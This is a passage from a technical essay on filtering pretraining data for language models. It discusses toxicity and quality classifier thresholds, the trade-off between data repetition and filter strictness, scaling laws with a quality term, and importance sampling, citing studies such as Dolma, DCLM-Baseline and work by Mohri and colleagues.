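Filtering with the word list alone lowered accuracy by almost six points and toxicity only slightly. Adding the trigger phrases reduced toxicity further and restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign that the second filter produced a better corpus overall, but the result is surprising because the third corpus is a subset of the second, and both filters together removed only 3.7% of the original text. When they instead took the model trained on word-list-filtered text and continued training it on the doubly filtered text, toxicity fell to 0.80 while accuracy stayed at 61.89%. Only the drop in toxicity therefore appears in both experiments. Perspective, which supplied the toxicity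 scores, also did not flag most of the documents that the trigger phrases removed, so it measured a somewhat different kind of harm.

### Dolma's two thresholds

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-trillion-token English corpus from the Allen Institute for AI and includes a test of threshold choice. The team trained two fastText classifiers on a public set of labelled forum comments, one to detect hate and one to detect obscene content. They ran both over sentences from Common Crawl and removed every sentence whose score exceeded a limit τ, so a lower τ is stricter.

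One study compared thresholds of τ = 0.4, which removed 5.5–7.3% of the content, and τ = 0.0004, which removed 29.1–34.9%. For each threshold, the researchers trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens and tested it on eight benchmarks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning. The stricter threshold, τ = 0.0004, generally gave better models.

They adopted the lenient setting anyway, because the strict one would have left too little text for a corpus of two to three trillion tokens. To their surprise, their quality, toxicity and duplicate filters removed mostly different text. Two filters that each remove 30% of a corpus leave 70% if they remove the same text, but only 49% if their choices are independent. The shortage was also partly due to their decision to save storage and compute by downloading only as much of Common Crawl as they expected to need.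 They used 25 of its snapshots, when 97 existed by early 2024. They planned to start with more text in later versions and filter it more strictly.

The two settings were so far apart because most sentences scored close to 0 or close to 1. Soldaini and colleagues say that any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would give similar results. Moving τ within that range therefore does little to trade one error for the other. To remove much more text, a developer has to set τ low enough to remove some of the many sentences that scored near 0, where the classifier detected almost no sign of toxicity.

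Toxic text can't account for most of what the strict setting removed. If 5% of the content were toxic and the filter caught all of it, between 83% and 86% of the removed text would still be acceptable. The models still improved on average. A harmless sentence can teach a model little, so the false removal rate for toxicity may overstate how much a strict filter hurts a model. The benchmarks did not measure toxicity, and Soldaini and colleagues warn that results from models of this size may not carry over to larger ones.

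### Setting and auditing thresholds since 2025

Few developers now publish enough detail for outsiders to check their thresholds. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most did not include the scripts needed to reproduce their filters. They list ten models whose reports do not mention filtering harmful text, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They also applied seven filters to Common Crawl samples and measured the share of mentions of people that each removed, which ranged from about 0.1% for Perspective to between 33% and 45% for one quality-based filter.

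A published removal rate is hard to interpret without an estimate of the classifier's error rates. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored 500 billion tokens with a safety classifier that grades documents from 0 to 5. They treated grades of 3 and above as harmful, which flagged 5.5% of the tokens. If the classifier catches 80% of harmful text and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, then 5.7% of the corpus is harmful. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless text instead, only 0.7% of the corpus is harmful, and about nine tenths of the flagged text is harmless.

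Only people reading samples can separate these cases, and they may disagree. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four pretraining filters, including Dolma's classifier at its default threshold, on sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two annotators read 500 sentences and judged whether to remove each one and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a description of scraping a wart to examine it, which one annotator wanted to keep for its health information.

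The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an estimate for a whole corpus. The annotators agreed on 85% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. The formulas above assume a single true answer for each document, but estimates of c and f from labels like these depend on who did the labelling. Several of the systems flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often than other mentions.

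Stranisci and colleagues also looked for misses. They ran three guardrail models, which normally screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. The guardrails classified between 1.5% and 4.2% of them as unsafe. The true miss rate is probably lower, because the guardrails flagged many of these sentences for privacy or intellectual property, which the filters do not target, and the annotators would have kept 91.3% of the flagged sentences. The filters still passed some sentences that the annotators wanted to remove, such as advertisements for cannabis sweets.

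Misses are harder to measure than false removals because bad documents are rare in the text that remains. If 70% of the discarded text is acceptable, a random sample of 100 discarded documents will usually give an estimate within nine percentage points of that figure. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.4% of the kept documents are bad requires checking about 750 of them at random and finding no bad ones.

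Some developers accept more false removals to limit misses. *MONET* (2026), which describes a data set of captioned images, reports removing an image if any one of several detectors flagged it. Suppose a developer combined two detectors this way, each with the lenient setting's 80% catch rate and 10% false removal rate. If their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 96% and wrongly remove 19%, both better than the strict setting in the table. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. *MONET* then reports searching the remaining images for the 100 nearest neighbours of a few known unsafe images and finding nothing harmful. This check can reveal missed images that resemble the known ones, but it doesn't estimate how many others remain.

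A developer can also use two thresholds, as multi-stage filters for dangerous knowledge partly do. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing the smaller data sets used in later training stages, takes the highest of Detoxify's six toxicity scores for each text. Its example configuration keeps texts that score below 0.1 and rejects those that score above 0.5. A language model can judge the cases in between. For clinical, legal or social science text, the toolkit's developers recommend raising the lower threshold to 0.2, so that fewer harmless discussions of sensitive subjects need a second check.

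The second check avoids some false removals but uses more compute, which can be a large amount at the scale of pretraining. Minder and colleagues used a language model to write short comments on 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of their corpus. This took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice what they needed to train a 3-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus. For a much larger model, the check would be a small share of the total compute, because training compute grows with the model's size and the compute for judging the documents does not.

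## When is more text worth more than better text?

A stricter threshold leaves less text even if the classifier makes no mistakes, so a developer who has fixed the amount of training in advance has to reuse what remains. Let P be the number of tokens in the original pool, Z the pass rate, and T the token budget, meaning the number of tokens the model processes over the whole of training. Then

epochs = T / (Z · P)

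For a fixed number of training tokens, halving the pass rate doubles the number of epochs, or full passes over the filtered text. DCLM-Baseline, the finished corpus of Li and colleagues, holds 3.8 trillion tokens. The widely used Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would then need 20 trillion tokens, or about 5.3 epochs of DCLM-Baseline. Many developers now train far longer than this, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto use a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter, taken from DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, even a model with 100 billion parameters would need 60 trillion tokens, or about 16 epochs.

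### How much real filters keep

Mohri and colleagues measured the pass rates of five filters on a random sample of Common Crawl. The last column of the table applies those rates to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, with a budget of 60 trillion.

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens kept | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | pages with at least two occurrences of common words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% | 0.5 |
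| Repetition | pages without too many duplicated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 0.6 |
| English | pages that a fastText classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 0.9 |
| RefinedWeb | pages that pass all of these and several similar rules | 13% | 1.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages left after removing duplicates and applying the quality classifier | 2.1% | 12 |

The epoch count for DCLM-Baseline is 12 here and 16 above because the published corpus is smaller than 2.1% of the pool. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter keeps 2.4% of a pool of 280 trillion tokens. By any of these counts, the filter discards more than 97% of the text.

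Duplicates can raise the true amount of repetition further. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as much raw crawl.

Toxicity filters usually remove much less text than quality thresholds, which lead developers to train on the same text ten times. Removing 5% of a corpus raises the number of epochs by about 5%, and removing 35%, roughly the most that Dolma's strict toxicity setting removed, raises it by about 54%.

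### What a repeated token is worth

Until 2023 most developers of large language models made only one pass over their training data, and some researchers advised against reusing data at all. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested that advice in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by training more than 400 models on subsets of C4. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size made one pass over 178 billion. The first model's final loss on held-out text was only 0.5% higher.

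From such runs they fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss. For U unique tokens and k epochs,

effective data = U · (1 + 15 · (1 − e^(−(k − 1)/15)))

The constant 15 comes from the fit. The formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of U |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 32 | 14.1 |
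| no limit | 16.0 |

Training for four epochs is nearly as good as having four times the data, but going from 16 to 32 epochs doubles the compute and adds about a third to the effective amount of data. Training on DCLM-Baseline for 20 trillion tokens is worth about 18 trillion fresh tokens, slightly less than the roughly 20 trillion a trillion-parameter model needs under the Chinchilla rule. Repeating DCLM-Baseline can never make it worth more than about 61 trillion fresh tokens.

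The formula has no term for the harm that repeating data can do. A model trained on the same data too many times starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues report that their formula greatly underestimates the loss of models whose loss rose partway through training, such as some they trained for 44 epochs.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" tested filters under a fixed training budget of 84 billion tokens, starting from 178 billion tokens of the web corpus C4. Keeping the quarter of the text that was most predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia left 44 billion tokens, and training on them for almost two epochs improved results on 19 language tasks. Removing every document that shared a 100-character passage with another left 21 billion tokens, and training on those for four epochs brought no improvement. The paper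 recommends filtering only noisy corpora, though C4 had already gone through several filters before these tests.

### Thresholds that loosen as compute grows

If repetition has diminishing value, the best threshold should depend on the training budget. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* for models that match images with captions. Their pool held 128 million image–caption pairs, and a standard filter kept the 10% whose captions best fitted the images. When training processed 128 million pairs, using only the filtered pairs gave accuracy 7.5 percentage points higher than using the whole pool, averaged over 18 tasks. When training processed more than 450 million pairs, using the whole pool gave higher accuracy. At 450 million, a model trained on the filtered pairs had processed each one about 35 times.

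They then divided the pool into tenths by score and measured how useful each tenth was. In their model, error falls with the number of pairs n in proportion to n^b, where a more negative b means more useful data, and b shrinks towards zero each time the data is repeated. Doubling the data would cut the reducible error by about 12% for the best tenth (b = −0.18) and 7% for the fourth-best (b = −0.10). But after four epochs, another pass over the best tenth was less useful than a first pass over the fourth-best.

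The fitted curves predicted the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from keeping the top 10% for budgets up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. The exact figures don't transfer to language models. Image-caption training of this kind compares every image in a batch with every caption, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool. Goyal and colleagues expect that a pool ten times larger might considerably delay the point at which looser filtering gives better results.

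### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a language model with enough compute needs a filter. They drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied each of the five filters to it. They then trained models of up to a billion parameters on the unfiltered pool and the five filtered versions, increasing the number of training steps until the loss stopped improving or the compute ran out. They measured loss on three collections of cleaner text: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, a set of texts written by a language model.

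Training on the unfiltered pool gave worse models than any of the five filters at low compute, but better models than any of them at high compute. Models with 15 million parameters did better on filtered text, and for the four looser filters that advantage showed no sign of disappearing with more training. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool overtook all five filters after enough training, and larger models reached that point earlier. The best loss from unfiltered training was 3.37 nats, with the billion-parameter model.

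The English filter removed 72% of the tokens, presumably most of them in other languages. The removed text still helped the large models, even though the evaluation texts were in English.

DCLM-Baseline was at an unusual disadvantage in this comparison because its 2.1% of the pool was only about 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave it 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, but large models trained on the whole pool still did better.

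They also added deliberate junk, some of it random strings of letters and some of it real web pages with the words in random order. Small models got worse. At 330 million parameters, adding shuffled pages totaling twice the size of the pool improved the loss after about 11 billion tokens of training, perhaps because a shuffled sentence about Paris still contains "France" and "capital". But the shuffled pages worsened the model's predictions of the first few tokens of a document, where it has too little context to tell whether the text is shuffled.

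Two simple mathematical models suggest why network size matters. In one, a linear network of rank r has to learn k prediction tasks whose inputs never overlap, and each task uses one unit of rank. The lowest achievable error is the unavoidable noise plus the error from the tasks that don't fit. Junk tasks do no harm if r is at least k, but if r is smaller, a common junk task can displace a rare useful one.

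The other model treats a prediction as a weighted vote among similar training examples. Let a be the share of the vote that supports the right answer before filtering, c the share of right-answer examples that the filter keeps, and w the share of wrong-answer examples it keeps, all weighted by similarity. Filtering lowers the loss by

−ln( a + (1 − a) · w / c )

A filter that keeps all the right examples and half the wrong ones lowers the loss by 0.05 nats if 90% of the examples were already right, and by 0.29 nats if 50% were. A strict filter that kept 1% of the right examples and 2% of the wrong ones would raise the loss by 0.10 nats in the 90% case. A filter helps only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong examples than of the right ones.

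To estimate which case applies to the web, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages matching keywords from test questions in astronomy, biology, medical genetics and world religions. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each page supported the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in every subject. This brief check on factual questions can't be extended to opinion or abuse, where a page has no correct answer to support.

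### From ten billion tokens to the whole web

A pool of 670 million tokens is tiny, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb alone on pools of up to 10 billion tokens, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. They recorded how much training the unfiltered pool needed to beat the best loss that RefinedWeb reached after any amount of training. For the billion-parameter model:

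| Pool | Epochs needed | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million | about 1 | about 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | about 3 | about 6 billion |
| 10 billion | about 10 | about 100 billion |

When the pool grew 15-fold, the training needed to justify using all of it grew about 150-fold. With an 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but never did on the largest. Larger models needed fewer epochs, so a developer can keep the unfiltered text ahead only by scaling up the model along with the pool.

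To project the result to all 240 trillion tokens, they fitted curves to the crossing points twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four epochs. Both fits put the crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a training run takes about 6 × parameters × tokens of them. They estimate that the largest known runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and they cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP runs by 2030.

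The two projections agree on compute but differ tenfold on model size. At 10³⁰ FLOP, a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained on about 42 passes over Common Crawl, while four epochs imply about 170 trillion parameters.

Both also extrapolate far beyond the data, since the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested. Some of the crossing points were themselves extrapolated from runs that stopped before the curves crossed. Duplicates become more common in larger samples of the web, and the pool predates 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text. Mohri and colleagues list both issues as limitations. The projection covers only RefinedWeb, so it gives no crossover for a milder filter, such as one that kept 80% of the pool.

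The main measure was loss on held-out text. Results on three question-answering benchmarks followed roughly the same trends but were much noisier. None of the experiments tested safety. A model that predicts clean text better after training on the entire pool has also learned from the pool's abuse, and neither loss on C4 nor accuracy on physics questions measures how often it produces abuse. Someone who filters to keep insults out of a chatbot can therefore learn from these results only how much the filter might raise the loss, at a scale that nobody has reached. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while compute is the bottleneck, and by their figures it is the bottleneck by a factor of 2,000.

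### Comparisons at equal compute

Fang and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models on ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline and on one epoch of RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger, so both runs used the same compute. The models trained on the filtered text did better on average across 22 tasks at every size they tried, up to 12.6 billion parameters.

The result depended on weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks a model's parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. For the largest model trained on DCLM-Baseline, the average score fell from 0.550 after one epoch of fresh text to 0.489 after ten epochs over a tenth as much text. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-epoch score to 0.523. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that with scarce data the best weight decay is 30 times the standard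 value. Combining this with more epochs, larger models and ensembles matched the paper's baseline with about a fifth of the data.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Fang and colleagues held compute fixed and gave RefinedWeb only one pass. Mohri and colleagues compared the best results that each corpus could reach at any compute, and found that filters do better with small models and short runs. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, ten epochs on the same text are worth 7.8 epochs of fresh text, so filtered text repeated ten times has to be only about 1.3 times as valuable per token to beat a single pass over ten times as much text. Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse if data become much scarcer than compute, with a couple of passes over RefinedWeb beating heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline.

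Jha and colleagues ran a more extreme test at equal compute. They trained models with 80 million active parameters on one pass over unfiltered web text, on 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline, and on mixtures of the two. For any given number of passes, a larger share of filtered text gave a better model. But one pass over the unfiltered text beat 32 passes over the filtered text, and that 32-to-1 ratio roughly matches the real difference in size between the two. They conclude that a filter of intermediate strictness, with moderate repetition, would probably beat both.

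Jha and colleagues mainly studied mixture-of-experts models, a design common among recent large models. Each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so only some parameters are active at a time. Mohri and colleagues had tested only dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. Jha and colleagues found that 80-million-parameter dense models could train for eight epochs with little damage, while mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters began to get worse at four. At 32 epochs, the mixture-of-experts models had become worse than the dense ones. The damage depended on total parameters, including inactive ones. The router may contribute to it, since it settles early in training and then sends each expert nearly the same tokens on every pass. Randomly switching off parts of the network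 during training reduced the damage, but no remedy matched fresh text. Developers of mixture-of-experts models therefore have more reason to loosen a filtering threshold than experiments on dense models suggest.

### Adding quality to the scaling formulas

The older scaling laws predict loss from model size and the number of training tokens, as if all tokens were alike. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality term Q, between 0 and 1:

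loss = A / N^α + B / (D^β · Q^γ) + L₀

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L₀ the loss that no model can get below. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The derivation treats noisy text as a smaller amount of clean text, so D tokens of quality Q are worth D · g(Q) clean tokens, where g rises with Q and g(1) = 1.

This form shows why the answer depends on compute. Suppose 20% of a pool is corrupt, so Q = 0.8, and a perfect filter removes exactly that part. If the compute budget is too small to use all the filtered text, D is the same with or without the filter, and filtering is better because it raises Q. If the developer can use everything, the filtered corpus is worth 0.8 of the pool's size and the unfiltered pool is worth g(0.8) of it. For the kind of noise found in a blurred measurement, the derivation gives g(Q) = Q, so the two are worth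 the same. For randomly flipped labels, g(Q) is close to Q², so the unfiltered pool is worth about 0.64 and filtering is better. If g(Q) is greater than Q, the unfiltered pool is better.

Subramanyam and colleagues report this slower, sublinear decay in experiments on translation and on C4 text. Taken literally, it means that even a perfect filter would lower the best achievable result. But they made the low-quality data by adding noise, and a web page full of advertisements may not behave like a good page with random errors.

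Another way to get more text, besides tolerating low scores, is to filter the low-scoring text again with a more specific method. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) did this with a web corpus sorted into 200 tiers by score, starting with tiers 191 to 199, just below the top one. Models trained on the refiltered text had a 13.7% lower loss on two standard programming tests than models trained on the unfiltered top tier, and a 10.9% lower loss on a mathematics test. The advantage held at every compute budget tested. Refiltered text from tiers 150 to 190 also beat the top tier on programming, by 11% to 12%. The original score had ranked much of the most useful text for these tasks below its cut-off, so part of the apparent conflict between quality and volume came from the score.

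## What does a quality classifier's score measure?

The most common quality classifiers learn to separate a small reference set from random web pages. Their scores depend equally on how closely a page resembles the reference set and how rare such pages are on the web, though developers usually treat the score as a measure of resemblance to good text alone.

### A ratio of two likelihoods

As before, p(x) is the probability of drawing document x from the web corpus. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of drawing it from the reference set, and suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each. Among all the training copies of x, the share that comes from the reference set is then p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p(x)). The classifier's training loss is lowest when its score equals this share, so an ideal classifier returns

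s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p(x)) = L(x) / (1 + L(x))

Here L(x) = p_ref(x) / p(x) is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as common the document is in the reference set as on the web. The score increases with L, so a threshold t on the score is equivalent to a threshold τ = t / (1 − t) on L. A threshold of 0.5 on the score keeps documents that are at least as common in the reference set as on the web, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps those at least nine times as common in the reference set.

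Nait Saada and colleagues base their analysis of quality filters on this ratio. Halving a document's probability on the web raises its score by the same amount as doubling its probability in the reference set. The table shows this effect for an invented corpus and reference set.

| Kind of text | Share of web | Share of reference set | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 2% | 20% | 10 | 0.91 |
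| Plain-language explanations | 8% | 32% | 4 | 0.80 |
| News and blog articles | 40% | 44% | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| Advertising | 50% | 4% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Articles are the largest part of the reference set, but keeping only the top-scoring 10% of documents removes every article, because articles are also common on the web.

Real classifiers only approximate the ratio, and they can use any feature that differs between the two collections. One of the reference sets in the experiments was OpenOrca, about three million answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Its documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on it gave short pages higher scores. Changing which OpenOrca documents were used for training did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the researchers also chose shorter web documents for the other half of the training data. Using length was correct for estimating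 the ratio, since a document's length is evidence of which collection it came from, but it is a mistake to read the resulting score as a measure of quality.

Not all quality classifiers estimate this ratio. An ideal version of the FineWeb-Edu classifier would return the average grade that its language model gives to similar pages. Style also affects these scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The mean FineWeb-Edu grade rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from a score of 2 or lower to passing the usual threshold of 3. The mean scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, from about 1.2 to 1.6.

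Rewriting may have made some pages clearer, and so better for teaching. But the language model that supplied the grades caused part of the inflation. Three people graded each of 100 pages by the same written criteria, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

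### The filtered corpus as a reweighted reference set

The definition of L implies that p(x) = p_ref(x) / L(x). Substituting this into the formula for conditioning on a passing score gives a result that Nait Saada and colleagues use to explain their experiments:

p_t(x) = p(x) · 1[L(x) ≥ τ] / Z = p_ref(x) · 1[L(x) ≥ τ] / (Z · L(x))

The filtered corpus is thus the reference set with a weight on each document. The weight is zero below the threshold and 1 / (Z · L(x)) above it, so documents that barely pass get the largest weight. In the example, keeping the top 10% gives worked solutions a weight of 1 and explanations a weight of 2.5. Worked solutions make up 20% of both the reference set and the filtered corpus, while explanations go from 32% of the reference set to 80% of the filtered corpus.

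This reweighting determines how well a model trained on the filtered text predicts the reference set, as measured by the KL divergence from the set to the model. The divergence would be infinite if the filter excluded some of the reference set and the model copied the filtered distribution exactly, but real models always give unfamiliar text some probability. The last column therefore gives the divergence, in nats per document, for a model that draws 95% of its documents from the filtered distribution and 5% from the unfiltered web.

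| Share of web kept | Solutions | Explanations | Articles | Advertising | KL from reference set to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 8% | 40% | 50% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 4% | 16% | 80% | 0% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 1.11 |
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.47 |

Removing the advertising brings the model closer to the reference set. Stricter filtering moves it away again, because it removes text that is common in the reference set. Keeping only the highest-scoring documents produces a worse model of the reference set than not filtering.

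### Better test results, worse predictions of the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues found this U-shaped pattern in trained models. Their pool was RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. Their reference sets included OpenOrca, a collection of scientific text called KnowledgePile, mathematical web pages from OpenWebMath, and the combination of instructions and forum explanations that Li and colleagues chose for DCLM-Baseline. Another consisted of about 2,250 questions from ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school-level multiple-choice science questions.

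For each reference set, they trained a logistic regression, a classifier that scores each document using a weighted sum of numbers that summarize it. They then kept different fractions of the pool and trained a 350-million-parameter model on about 8 billion tokens from each. Even the smallest fraction had enough text to train without repetition, so scarcity did not affect the results.

Accuracy on ARC-Easy mostly rose as the filter kept less data. With OpenWebMath as the reference set, it dipped at the strictest filter, perhaps because the remaining pages were too specialised. Using ARC-Easy as the reference set gave the highest accuracy. Loss on the reference set fell and then rose as the filter became stricter, except when the reference set was ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on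 unfiltered web text, even though they answered more science questions correctly.

To find out why, the researchers divided KnowledgePile into ten equal bands by classifier score and measured each model's loss on every band. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring band and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. Averaging the ten curves gives the U-shaped curve. As the formula predicts, a strict filter selects web text similar only to the part of the reference set that is least like the rest of the web.

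The numerical summaries of KnowledgePile's high-scoring bands were closer to those of ARC-Easy than the lower-scoring bands' were. Continued training on only the top-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, while training on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile did not.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude from this that filtered web text can be better for training than the reference set itself, even when the reference set is large enough to train on. To test this, they used the top 20% of RedPajama-V2, as scored by the OpenOrca classifier, as a new, larger reference set. They then trained a second classifier to separate this set from the whole pool and kept the 1% it scored highest. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the larger reference set.

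The likelihood ratio makes this result less surprising. The enlarged set is a fifth of the pool, so each document in it is five times as common there as in the pool, and every other document has a ratio of zero. An ideal second classifier would therefore give every document in the enlarged set the same score and could not single out a top 1%. The ranking within the set must have come from the limits of logistic regression, whose score keeps rising with distance from the boundary between the two groups. Both classifiers used logistic regression, so the second ranking probably resembled the first. The experiment may then show little more than that keeping the top 1% worked better than keeping the top 20%, which fits the earlier trend. The enlarged set also consisted of web pages that had passed a filter, not curated text.

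### Matching the reference set by importance sampling

A developer who does want text distributed like the reference set can weight each web document by the same ratio, L(x), which a classifier's score gives as s(x) / (1 − s(x)). Drawing documents with probability proportional to p(x) · L(x) reproduces p_ref(x) exactly. Statisticians call this importance sampling. In the example, it would return 44% articles and 4% advertising, as in the reference set.

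Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, applied the idea to the Pile, a public collection of 1.6 billion text examples. They estimated the ratio from the frequencies of single words and word pairs in the two collections, then sampled documents by the resulting weights. Selecting 100 million documents took 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine. With Wikipedia and books as the reference set, they trained models from scratch and averaged their scores over GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Models trained on importance-sampled text averaged 82.3, compared with 81.5 for those trained on the documents a classifier scored highest and 80.3 for those trained on random documents. Models trained on the documents with the highest importance weights, without sampling, averaged 81.4, so the advantage came from the sampling, not from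 a better scorer.

Another method selects text by cluster instead of scoring individual documents. In *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*, Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024) grouped web text into clusters of similar passages, counted how often the reference set fell into each cluster, and sampled web text from the clusters at those frequencies. This assumes that any two passages in a cluster are equally useful for training. Smaller clusters make the assumption safer but make the frequencies harder to estimate from a small reference set. When the reference set consisted of questions from the test task, the method consistently beat a classifier that kept the top 2.5% of the web text.

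Nait Saada and colleagues used their 350-million-parameter models to compare importance sampling by this clustering method with their filters, with two reference sets. Importance sampling gave a low loss on the reference set, as intended. It also gave better ARC-Easy accuracy when ARC-Easy was the reference set, but the classifier filter gave better accuracy when the reference set was OpenOrca. Developers often say they filter by classifier because they lack enough reference text. If that were the only reason, a closer imitation of the reference text should have worked better in both cases.

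On GLUE, by contrast, importance sampling beat selecting the top-scoring documents when the reference set was general. The experiments differ in several respects. Xie and colleagues trained a type of model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They also selected from a collection whose makers had already filtered part of it with a classifier, so a threshold had less poor text to remove. Neither method is better for every combination of pool, reference set and test.

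Importance sampling can also repeat text too often when the pool is small. If worked solutions make up 2% of the pool and 20% of the target, the sampler uses each solution ten times as often as a random draw would. When Grangier and colleagues reduced their pool to the 120 billion tokens that one training run used, their method repeated text 22.5 times on average, and its benefit vanished later in training.

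### Does high-scoring text teach a model to predict low-scoring text?

A quality score might order text from clean to dirty even if it does not measure closeness to the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test of this called data conditioning. A clean dataset is better conditioned than a dirty one if a model trained on it predicts the dirty data at least as well as a model trained on the dirty data does.

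With perfect training, a model trained on clean text could at best tie with one trained on dirty text at predicting dirty text. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, however, and a model may learn grammar and word meanings faster from clean text. When that gain is large enough, a developer with enough clean text has no reason to train on dirty text, even if the goal is to predict it.

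The researchers created text of known quality by randomly shuffling the words in some documents. They trained models on mixtures with different shares of shuffled documents and tested each model on every mixture. Models trained on less shuffled mixtures generally predicted the more shuffled mixtures better than models trained on the more shuffled mixtures did. Models trained on entirely unshuffled text were the exception, presumably because they had never seen a shuffled document. The pattern held for models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, though it became narrower with more training data.

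Text sorted by the OpenOrca classifier showed no such order. When the researchers split the pool into bands by score, models trained on middle bands predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% did. They also did better on the bottom 30%. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that the middle bands may be more varied, and they conclude that the score tracks style and subject more than quality.

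The likelihood ratio suggests why the two cases differ. A shuffled document is a damaged copy of a normal one, so most of what a model learns from normal text, such as which words occur together, still applies to it. A low-scoring web page is usually a different kind of page from a high-scoring one, and learning to predict worked solutions teaches a model little about how a news report or an advertisement continues.

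A developer might reasonably reject this test, since few people need a language model that predicts advertisements well. A score that fails the test does not rank pages by how much damage they have suffered, but high-scoring text may still be no worse for training a model to answer users' questions, which is mostly what benchmarks measure.

### Quality or resemblance to the benchmarks?

The gains from quality filters appear mainly in benchmark results, and benchmarks also influenced the filters. Li and colleagues chose their reference set by comparing the test results of models trained using each candidate. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a small language model, rates candidate text by how much it improves a nearly trained model, then uses the best candidates to train a quality classifier. A reference set chosen this way will tend to contain text that resembles test questions, even if nobody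 intends it.

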